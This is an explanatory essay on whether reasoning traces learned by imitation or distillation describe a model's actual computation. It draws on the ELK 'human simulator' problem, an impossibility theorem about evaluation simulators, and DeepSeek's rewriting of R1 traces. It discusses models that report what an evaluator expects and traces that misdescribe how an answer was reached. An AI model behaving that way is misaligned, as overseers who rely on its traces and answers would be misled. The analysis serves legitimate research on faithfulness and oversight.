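# Do reasoning traces learned by imitation report the model's own computation?

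## What is a model trained to do when it is trained on written reasoning?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Suppose a user asks how many good pencils remain in 3 boxes of 12 if 5 pencils are broken. The model may write "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31" and then answer 31. Developers often teach models to write this way by training them on worked solutions from people and from stronger models. The resulting text reads like a person thinking, but whether it describes how the model found its answer depends in part on what the training optimises.

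A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The model's internal computation is the long series of arithmetic operations that turns the input text into these probabilities. It is carried out on lists of numbers rather than words, and it depends on adjustable values called parameters.

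Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts the tokens of a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a smaller set of chosen texts, called targets. A target written by a person is called a demonstration. If another model wrote the targets, that model is called the teacher, the model being trained is the student, and the procedure is trace distillation.

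### The imitation loss

Let $x$ be a question, $r$ a trace of $m$ tokens and $y$ an answer of $n$ tokens. The imitation loss is the average negative log-probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the tokens of the target:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m+n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, r, y_{<j})\right)$$

Here $r_{<i}$ stands for the trace tokens before the $i$-th, and $y_{<j}$ for the answer tokens before the $j$-th. The loss is zero if the student gives every target token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities shrink. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss across many examples. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) writes the loss for trace distillation as a sum of the same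 terms, without dividing by length.

The pencil problem shows the arithmetic. Its target has eleven trace tokens and one answer token, and the probabilities below are invented.

| Position | Target token | Student's probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 2 | × | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 4 | = | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 6 | ; | 0.50 | 0.693 |
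| 7 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 8 | − | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 10 | = | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 11 | 31 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 12 (answer) | 31 | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The unrounded values in the last column add up to 2.867, and dividing by 12 gives a loss of 0.239. The largest contributions come from the first token and the semicolon, where the student spreads its probability over different wordings. The answer token contributes less than 2% of the total. At position 1, the student may have given most of the remaining probability to "12", the start of "12 × 3 = 36", which is equally correct. If training raises the probability of "3" from 0.50 to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.190, though the student has learned only which factor the author put first.

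During this calculation, the student predicts each token from the target's earlier text and writes none of its own. At position 7, it predicts the next token after the target's "3 × 12 = 36;", even if it would have written 38 itself. When the student is in use, it must predict from its own earlier text instead. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) treats this as a mismatch between training and use, and describes a remedy called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher supplies a training signal at every token.

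Everything in the formula is either text or the probability of text. The student's internal computation affects the loss only through the probabilities it produces, so two students that compute in different ways but assign the same probabilities have the same loss. The target contains no record of a teacher's internal states or a person's thoughts to compare with the student's computation. Knowledge distillation gives the student a richer signal by training it to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, but it still compares only outputs. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the SFT loss from distillation by replacing those probabilities with the token the teacher happened to write and dropping a term that does not depend on the student.

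The loss does shape the internal computation, since every training step changes the parameters. A student that correctly predicts "36" and "31" in problems it has never met must be computing those numbers somehow. But the formula does not determine whether that computation resembles the steps in the text. The student could therefore have become either a direct translator of its own computation or a human simulator that writes what a person would write.

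### Training on the answer alone

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no target trace. The model writes its own attempts, and an automatic check looks at the final answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the check as a function that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. With $V$ for the check, training raises the expected reward:

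$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, V(x,y)$$

The trace $r$ appears only as something the model produced before $y$. Developers can add a small reward for format. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without prior SFT. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to keeping the reasoning between designated markers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) states that the developers put no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

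The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm scored each attempt against its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts at the pencil problem end in the correct answer, 31, and all 16 keep to the format. The mean reward for correctness is then 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. A right attempt scores the same whether it adds 12 three times or multiplies, whereas SFT would favour whichever method the target used.

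An attempt that makes two mistakes and reaches 31 by luck also scores +0.58. Yue and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by reading traces by hand. Among the hardest problems that their RLVR-trained model could still solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 23 of 25 had at least one correct trace leading to a correct answer. This is reassuring about the written mathematics, but the model may have reached its answer by a different computation from the one it wrote down. Neither RLVR nor SFT inspects the internal computation. RLVR makes a writing habit more probable if it occurs in the model's own successful attempts, whereas SFT does so if it occurs in the target texts.

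*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) contrasts SFT, which uses a fixed set of texts written before training starts, with reinforcement learning, which needs new attempts from the current model at every step. According to Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, reasoning models are typically trained first with SFT on traces, which establishes the format, and then with reinforcement learning. A model that ends its training on RLVR may therefore still have learned much of its writing style through imitation.

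### Where the target texts come from

People wrote the early training targets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems with solutions in ordinary prose, of which 7,500 are for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. A typical solution works out that 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so 16 people get 6 each. The OpenAI team told the writers to explain their work as fully as possible and let them keep their own style. The team preferred prose to bare equations partly because it hoped to learn about the "internal monologues" of language models.

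Training on written steps improved accuracy. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning to give the final answer directly. However, a calculator produced some of the numbers in the model's solutions. The training texts had special marks around each calculation, and when the model wrote such a mark during the test, the calculator filled in the result. In a solution to the pencil problem, the model would have written the multiplication of 3 by 12, and the calculator would have supplied the 36.

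The best-documented case of trace distillation is the R1-Distill family, six models that DeepSeek released alongside its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek-AI give the size of the training set as 804,745 samples, of which about 600,000 concern reasoning and the rest such things as writing, translation and factual questions. The average sample runs to 5,355 tokens, so a short final answer carries far less weight in the loss than it does in the pencil example. The starting checkpoints (the already trained models from which the fine-tuning set out) came from two openly available families:

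- from Alibaba's Qwen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B;
- from Meta's Llama, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

The number before each B is the parameter count in billions. DeepSeek-AI trained each model with SFT for two or three passes through the data and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. They left it out to show what distillation could do by itself, although they expected reinforcement learning to raise the scores.

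The distillation samples may not all have come from R1. One appendix of the paper describes them all as R1's output, but another attributes the reasoning samples to an earlier checkpoint, from the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, and part of the remaining data to the training set of an older model, DeepSeek-V3. For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek-AI generated several responses to each question, kept only correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. R1's own traces were already readable partly because of rewriting by people and by another model. Trace distillation thus uses a check on the answer to filter the texts before training, but the loss has no term for correctness.

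Distillation was very effective at raising scores. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-AI also trained a model from the same Qwen checkpoint using large-scale reinforcement learning without distillation, and it solved 47.0%. But when Kajitsuka and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models that had already learned to follow instructions, the students scored lower after distillation than before in most configurations on five mathematics benchmarks.

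By late 2026 distillation is routine. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls it a common machine-learning technique and describes reasoning traces as especially valuable training data because they can contain information missing from the final answer. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report based on more than 300 documents, finds that distillation has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry in China and is common elsewhere. Neither source gives the share of models trained on reasoning traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that methods using traces most often train on text sampled from the teacher, partly because companies with closed models often withhold the probabilities behind that text.

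### Reliance and faithfulness

Two properties of a trace are easy to confuse. *Reliance* is how much the final answer changes when someone alters, cuts or hides the trace. *Faithfulness* is how well the trace describes the factors and steps that produced the answer.

Reliance is easier to measure than faithfulness, since an experimenter can intervene on the text. Silvestri and Cetin interrupted the traces of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer immediately. On GSM8K it got 19.0% right with 32 tokens of trace, 54.7% with 256, 91.6% with 1,024 and 94.5% with 8,192. Its answers relied heavily on the first thousand tokens and very little on the rest. Training also changed the degree of reliance. After the model learned to reproduce its full-trace answers from shortened traces, its score with 128 tokens rose from 26.3% to 63.5%. None of these figures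 is evidence about faithfulness, because measuring that requires some independent knowledge of what happened inside the model.

Either property can occur without the other, even when the traces are identical. One student might write "3 × 12 = 36" out of habit, because it has seen many exercises in which three boxes of pencils hold 36. It would write 36 even if each box held ten. It then reads the 36 back and subtracts 5. If an experimenter changes the 36 to 46, the answer becomes 41, so reliance is high, but the trace reports a multiplication that never took place. Another student might multiply 3 by 12 and subtract 5 internally while it processes the question, so that it has 31 ready before it writes anything. Its trace, "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31", describes those steps accurately, but changing the 36 to 46 leaves the answer at 31. If both students give the target tokens the probabilities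 in the table, both have an imitation loss of 0.239.

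## Is a learned trace a report of the model's computation or a prediction of what a person would write?

The imitation loss compares text with text, so it doesn't determine which kind of student training will produce. Researchers faced the same difficulty in another setting in 2021, when they asked how to train a model to answer questions truthfully if its trainers can check only some of the answers. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and introduced the terms *direct translator* and *human simulator*.

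### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

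Some plans produce footage that looks good even though the diamond has been stolen, for instance because a thief leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage, it must have represented the theft in some form, since the theft explains what the camera will show. To let the owner ask about it, the developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

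They train the reporter on cases that people can label with confidence, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of these cases. A direct translator converts what the predictor has represented into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those records for the diamond and reports its location. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

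The report makes this precise by supposing that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilistic dependence. The translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. The simulator feeds the footage and actions into the person's graph and infers the rest as the person would.

The two reporters give different answers when tampering succeeds. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, so the footage is identical. Asked whether the diamond is safe, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds because it receives the same observations. A direct translator answers yes in the first world and no in the second.

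Christiano had earlier drawn this contrast between an *intended policy*, which answers honestly and to the best of the model's ability, and an *instrumental policy*, which gives whatever answers get a low loss. The most straightforward way to get a low loss is to predict what a person would say.

### Why the simulator may be easier to learn

If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same training loss. Christiano and colleagues say it is then not obvious which one gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would find. A single mistake in the labels gives the simulator the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator contradicts it.

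The simulator may also need less computation or machinery than translation would. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest held in early 2022, describes the problem as especially hard when the person's picture of the world is much simpler than the predictor's, and when translating between the two takes a great deal of computation while working out what a person would believe takes little. Christiano had also argued that a model that already predicts people can reuse the same machinery to answer questions, whereas translation may need machinery of its own. Language models fit this description well, since pretraining consists largely of predicting text that people wrote.

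Training might also produce the translator. The predictor has to understand the situation to do its job, and the 2021 report accepts that putting this understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. However, the report considers the worst case. It rejects a training strategy as soon as it can describe one coherent situation in which the strategy produces a bad reporter, and it does not estimate how often such situations arise.

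Better data does not obviously help. One strategy in the report is to have a skilled person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. That would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an unusually thorough observer who checks the footage for each of a hundred weaknesses the operator might have exploited. The second reporter would pass the training and still miss any attack that relied on physics unknown to people. ARC suspected that a solution would need a loss term that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. ARC gave prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals in its contest, but it described counterexamples to all the main families of ideas.

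### How broadly to read "human simulator"

People disagree about how much the term covers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) stays close to the original meaning and uses it for a reporter of what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) replace it with "evaluation simulator" in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, because the labels might not come from a person.

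On another, structural reading, the main problem with the human simulator is that it computes its own answers and ignores the predictor's results. Whether it reasons like a person is secondary, and it need not aim to please people. On this reading, it fails on hard questions because training on easy ones never gave it the ability to answer them.

The structural reading is more useful for reasoning traces, because a student may write a human-looking explanation without aiming to mislead the reader. The important question is whether the words come from the computation that produced the answer or from a separate prediction of which words would be suitable.

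### From answers to traces

To apply the distinction to a trace, each part of the SmartVault needs a counterpart in the student.

| Role | In the SmartVault | In a student that writes a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Computation that works out what will happen | Computation that settles the answer |
| Reporter | Output that answers questions about the vault | Computation that chooses the words of the trace |
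| Labels | People's answers in easy cases | Target traces |
| Direct translator | Converts the predictor's representation into words | Writes the steps that produce the answer |
| Human simulator | Says what a person would conclude | Writes the steps a person would be expected to give |

The match is approximate because a language model has no separate component for reporting. The same layers determine the answer and produce the words, so the table describes functions of the computation, and one piece of computation may perform both functions.

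Two students are given the earlier problem of 3 boxes of 12 pencils with 5 broken pencils, and both write "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31" and answer 31. The *working student* has no answer when it starts to write. It multiplies 3 by 12 only when it reaches the place for the product, and writes 36. It later reads the 36 back, subtracts 5, writes 31, and copies that as its answer.

The *reciting student* works out the answer while it is still processing the question, and by a different method. It subtracts the 5 broken pencils from one box, which leaves 7, and adds the 24 from the other two boxes to get 31. It then writes the explanation that a schoolbook would give. To write 36 at the right place in that explanation, it may well multiply 3 by 12, but it doesn't use the result to reach 31.

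If both students assign the target tokens the probabilities in the earlier table, both again have a loss of 0.239. A training step might change them differently, since their parameters differ, but no term in the loss is lower for one student than for the other.

A third student computes the answer by the same route as the reciting student and tends to report that route, "12 − 5 = 7; 7 + 24 = 31", so it gives the target's first token, "3", a probability of only 0.05. Suppose it gives the later tokens the same probabilities as the other two students do, since by then it can see which method the target uses. Its negative log probability at the first position is 2.996 instead of 0.693, which raises the loss to 0.431. Training will push this student to stop reporting its route or to change the route. Imitation therefore favours neither the working student nor the reciting student, but it penalises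 an accurate report that differs from the target. The loss rewards this student for copying a target that is correct about the pencils but misdescribes the student's computation.

### How to tell the two students apart

As with the earlier pair of students, an experimenter could change the written 36 to 46. The working student would then answer 41, and the reciting student 31. Developers could build this test into the training data by including targets that carry a mistake through to the final answer, such as "3 × 12 = 46; 46 − 5 = 41". The two students would have different losses on these targets. But training on them would reward relying on the written steps, which does not guarantee faithfulness.

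To find out how the reciting student actually gets its answer, an experimenter has to intervene on its internal states. If they have found where it stores 31, they can overwrite that with 43, the answer for four boxes, without changing any of the text. The reciting student would then answer 43 right after writing a trace that ends in 31. The experimenter could also look for the 7 and the 24, change one of them, and see whether the answer changes. The working student has no stored answer to overwrite before it starts writing.

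A similar family of entries in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest, proposed by Abram Demski, makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that would alter the reporter's answer to one question, recomputes everything that depends on the changed state, and then asks the reporter other questions. Several entrants suggested a weaker test, which rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. ARC replied that a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fitted the footage. By the same reasoning, a trace that changes whenever the internal computation changes does not necessarily describe that computation.

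The reciting student is invented, but real models have shown some of the same behaviour. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, carry information about whether an answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant reasoning. Stopping the model at that point reduces accuracy little or not at all. This is good evidence that part of the computation can happen before the corresponding text is written, but weaker evidence for recitation in the full sense. A model may settle its answer halfway through a trace after using the first half to reach it, and the text it writes afterwards may still match what it did.

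### Where the analogy fails

ELK is about the outside world. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the diamond partly because these have plain answers and do not require anyone to interpret what the AI is trying to do. A complete solution to ELK could tell the owner where the diamond is without explaining how the predictor worked it out. Similarly, a trace can be honest about the world and still misdescribe the computation behind the answer. "3 × 12 = 36" is true of the pencils, and the reciting student may represent it as true, but it is not how the student reached 31.

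In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's text, so the nearest equivalent of a human simulator is a *teacher simulator*, which predicts what the teacher would write. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because the teacher learned from human writing and developers often filter its traces for readability. But the teacher may have habits that people don't, and the student will copy any of these that lower its loss.

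The largest difference is that the SmartVault's predictor never receives the reporter's answers as input, whereas a language model processes its own trace before it answers, so the trace can be part of the computation. This allows a third possibility, scratchpad use, in which the model reads the steps it has written and uses them to reach the answer. The working student does this. The earlier student that wrote 36 out of habit simulates the first step and uses the scratchpad for the second. A single trace can therefore contain steps of different kinds, and there may be no single answer to whether the whole trace is a report or a simulation.

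### Problems that need written steps

There is a theoretical reason to expect models to use a scratchpad on some problems. Transformers, the usual kind of language model, pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from many positions at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can therefore be too long to finish in a single pass.

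In one puzzle, each box in a numbered row holds a slip with the number of another box. The solver opens box 7, then the box named on its slip, and so on until they have opened 64 boxes, and gives the last number. A person would need 64 look-ups in succession. A transformer might take a shortcut by working out in parallel where every box leads after 2 openings, then 4, then 8, reaching 64 in 6 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows as the row and the chain get longer, while the number of layers stays the same. Whether a cleverer shortcut could remove this growth is an open question in complexity theory, though most computer scientists believe that none exists.

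The model can avoid the limit by writing down the number on each slip. Each pass then needs only one look-up, starting from the number just written. With $L$ layers and $m$ tokens written before the answer, the longest chain of successive layer operations grows from $L$ to roughly $(m+1)L$.

A student cannot recite on a problem beyond its single-pass limit, because it cannot settle the answer before it writes and the text has to carry intermediate results forward. On short problems like the pencil exercise, a capable model may be reciting, because it can solve them before it writes anything.

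Written steps need not be a full report of the model's computation, even when the model needs them. Up to $L$ layers of computation produce each token, and the text may not describe any of it. The model could open two boxes per pass and write every second number, or add remarks that play no part in finding the next box. It could also use a token to mean something other than its ordinary meaning. To succeed, the model only has to recover the result from what it wrote, whether or not a human reader could.

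A model can need the tokens of a trace even when those tokens report nothing. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) describes work by Pfau and colleagues in which inserting filler tokens, such as a row of dots, let a model do additional hidden computation and improved its performance on reasoning tasks. The dots give the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel. They cannot replace the written box numbers, because identical dots carry no result forward and so do not lengthen the chain of successive operations. The survey also describes a transformer that imitates a deeper model by running its layers several times in a loop, without writing the steps down. Whether a problem needs written steps therefore depends on the model's design as well as on the problem.

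### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues put ELK into mathematical form. They represent the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, some of which the developers cannot observe. The AI system, which they call an agent, receives a question about a variable $Y$ and gives an answer $D$. The answer is *honest* if it is the value of $Y$ that the agent considers most probable. An evaluator forms a best guess $E$, and the agent gets a reward if $D$ matches $E$. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of conditions if it acts optimally under all of them.

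One of their examples is an agent that judges whether code is correct, trained on a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every training verdict is right, the agent might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The paper has two main results about training:

- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning mistakes that the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
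- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, provided that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents.

The proof of the second result compares two rewards:

$$U = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D = \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid \text{inputs}), \qquad \tilde{U} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D = E$$

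Each is 0 otherwise. The first rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the second rewards agreement with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour is optimal for both, so an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ looks perfect in training. When conditions mislead the evaluator, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

The word "impossibility" overstates this result. The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, but it does not show that a simulator is the likely outcome. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm might return either agent. Real training could strongly favor simple solutions, and if honest agents were simpler, it might produce them almost every time. The theorem also does not rule out training that uses information from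 inside the model. It covers only questions about the values of variables, and it assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables.

The paper's argument extends easily to imitation of short answers, though the paper does not discuss reasoning traces or imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, the label replaces $E$, and the loss is lowest when the student assigns the label probability 1. If each question has one right answer and every label is right, a student that answers honestly and one that simulates the labeller both reach the minimum loss.

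For traces, the fit depends on what $Y$ is. If the trace is a series of claims about the pencils, such as the number in three full boxes, it resembles a series of short answers. But if $Y$ is the step that the student's own computation took, the label may be wrong, because the target's author wrote it without seeing that computation. For the student that starts with 12 − 5, the label "3 × 12" is wrong, and the student can predict it from the question. This looks like a learnable mistake, and the gap between 0.431 and 0.239 is the resulting pressure to copy it.

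Even so, the first result does not strictly apply. It requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward, whereas each token of a trace affects what the model computes next. It also treats $Y$ as a fact about the world that training does not change. But training does change a student's computation, so a student can remove the mistake by adopting the procedure in the target, as the working student does. Neither the theorem nor the loss determines how often real students do this.

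## Do the training texts record how their answers were found?

A student that imitated its training texts perfectly would write what their authors would have written, so its traces could record how a problem was solved only as well as those texts did. A text is a *derivation* if writing it was part of how the author found the answer and the author left the working unchanged. It is a *justification* if the author already had the answer and wrote the text to explain it. A justification can be entirely correct and still leave out how the author found the answer.

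A record of how an answer was found can match, word for word, a solution written afterwards. "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31" might come from a person who multiplied and then subtracted, one who first took 5 from a single box of 12 and then wrote the standard solution, or one who found 31 at the back of the book. Knowing how an author produced a text is therefore often more informative than reading it closely.

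### Solutions written by people

Published solutions to hard problems usually leave out the search. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, use this to explain why models trained on such solutions struggled with advanced mathematics. With $x$ for the question, $r$ for the written solution and $y$ for the answer, they picture the author's work as

$$x \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (r, y)$$

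Each $z$ is a thought that the author had before writing the solution, such as an idea that failed or a special case that suggested a pattern. Xiang and colleagues call this hidden sequence the *Meta Chain-of-Thought*. The training text contains only the part in brackets. Writing $z$ for the whole sequence of thoughts, the probability of a solution is a sum over all the ways an author might have arrived at it:

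$$p(r, y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(r, y \mid x, z)$$

The imitation loss trains the student to match the left-hand side from texts that contain no $z$. This may be easy if the search is short, but if the search is most of the work, the student has to do an equivalent search internally before it writes the first step, or guess how the solution begins.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on a straight line. The line rotates clockwise around that point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats forever. The task is to show that some choice of starting point and line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and begins by choosing a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups.

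Xiang and colleagues report that only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools, such as the outline around the outermost points, without success. Those who succeeded experimented with drawings. The written solution mentions none of this, and a reader can't see why the halving line is useful until the later steps explain how the line moves. A student trained on that text learns to write the halving line first, even though the contestants found it after experimenting.

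Xiang and colleagues accept, however, that textbook solutions to simple school algebra exercises show the general process people use to solve them. The GSM8K demonstrations probably do too, since a problem about batches of cookies requires little search that a solution could leave out, although a practised writer may know the answer before writing the first line.

Their numerical evidence is indirect. On HARP, a benchmark of competition problems, most models wrote solutions about as long as people's. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also did so on the easiest problems, but it wrote far more on harder ones, where its lead in accuracy was generally larger. Xiang and colleagues infer that ordinary models reproduce the finished solutions in their training data and that o1's longer traces are closer to how people find such solutions. The pattern fits their argument, but token counts don't measure what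 the extra tokens contribute. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may do part of the search internally.

### Asking people to write down the search

If published solutions omit the search, developers could ask people to include it. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried this with 50 problems from an online mathematics forum, most of them at the level of American high-school competitions. The authors were volunteers who had once competed in mathematics and were now students, professors and engineers. They produced four versions of each solution:

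1. a very detailed account of their thinking, with an instruction not to imitate the style of reasoning models;
2. a version in marked phases, with headings such as "But wait..." for an obstacle and another for a new approach;
3. a version with an added section on special cases and simplified forms of the problem;
4. a version that presented the steps in the order in which a solver might discover them.

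For comparison, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview generated 512 solutions to each of the same problems. For each problem, Du and colleagues kept one solution with the correct answer and a length close to 3,000 tokens, so that the model's texts were not much longer than the volunteers'.

They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, on each set of 50 texts. They tested each trained model on 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, each with a single number as its answer. Each model made 64 attempts at every problem. The table gives the average accuracy of one attempt and the accuracy of the most common answer among the 64.

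| Training texts | Average tokens | One attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Volunteers, version 2 | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Volunteers, version 3 | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| Volunteers, version 4 | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Version 4, edited by a model from instructions | 2,591 | 7.82% | 17.97% |
| Version 4, edited by a model from instructions and examples | 1,367 | 10.03% | 15.62% |
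| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |

The volunteers' texts helped the student very little. When Du and colleagues put 20 of QwQ's traces in the same model's prompt without training it, it scored 5.38% and 13.28%. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger mathematics model that doesn't write long traces, scored 11.72% and 16.14%.

Du and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem informally, so they often state a conclusion before the steps that support it. Du and colleagues call this a "non-causal narrative" that masks the process of discovery. A model is more likely to write that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then that the triangle is equilateral. The second explanation is that several people wrote the 50 solutions, each in their own style, whereas QwQ's texts are much more uniform.

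The scores give little support to the explanation based on order. Version 4, which was meant to fix the order, did slightly better than version 3 but worse than version 1. But this is a weak test, because the volunteers already knew how each problem came out. They could write the steps in an order in which someone might have found them, but the actual order might already have been lost.

The explanation from style has somewhat more support, since editing by a model made the texts more uniform and raised the scores. But the editing also shortened the texts, in one case by more than half. Another possibility is that QwQ's wording was easier for the student to learn because the two models belong to the same family. The sample is also small, and QwQ's traces didn't help the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the student. The experiment does show that a person's record of a search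 is hard to get, since even people instructed to document their thinking in great detail tended to reconstruct it afterwards. It doesn't establish that such a record is a poor training text.

A text can also show a search that never happened. Du and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, to write as if thinking aloud. Their prompt included sample phrases such as "Hmm, let me see..." and instructions to add self-doubt and correction. In another variation, they gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, and it merged them into one text containing a mistake and its correction. The model never made that mistake on the way to the answer. Training on 4,953 of these merged solutions gave an accuracy of 11.10%, slightly below that of the larger mathematics model.

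### How DeepSeek rewrote its first training traces

A teacher given only the question cannot be explaining an answer that someone supplied. It may still reach the answer internally before it writes, as the reciting student does, but it at least produced the text in the order shown. Developers then select from these traces and sometimes rewrite them.

DeepSeek did both when it built R1. R1-Zero, trained only by reinforcement learning, wrote traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore prepared several thousand more readable traces for a first round of SFT, known as the cold start. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the preparation:

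- R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of questions.
- Automatic filters kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format, and removed repetitive or mixed-language text.
- Human annotators converted traces into a more natural, conversational style.
- A language model rewrote more traces in that style, using the annotators' versions as examples.
- People checked the results again for quality and consistency.

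DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that began by making sense of the problem and then reasoned in detail, with reflection and checking. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek described its motive as "primarily product-driven", saying that users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it resembles first-person thought.

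DeepSeek-AI acknowledge that the model's vivid reasoning style may lead users to trust it more than they should. They write that the reasoning patterns primarily reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

That warning applies to the voice of the traces, but less well to some of their other features. R1-Zero never trained on the rewritten texts, yet partway through training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Reinforcement learning thus favoured some human-sounding habits without help from annotators, presumably drawing on phrases from the model's pretraining data.

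It is unclear how much of the reasoning changed during the rewriting. A short solution for the user follows each trace, and DeepSeek's prompt for writing that solution required it to stay faithful to the trace and add no new steps. The paper prints no such requirement for rewriting the trace. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis of the model, notes that the exact composition of the cold-start data is unknown. A rewritten trace may preserve every mathematical step that R1-Zero took, but its pauses and its use of "I" are not evidence of how R1-Zero worked.

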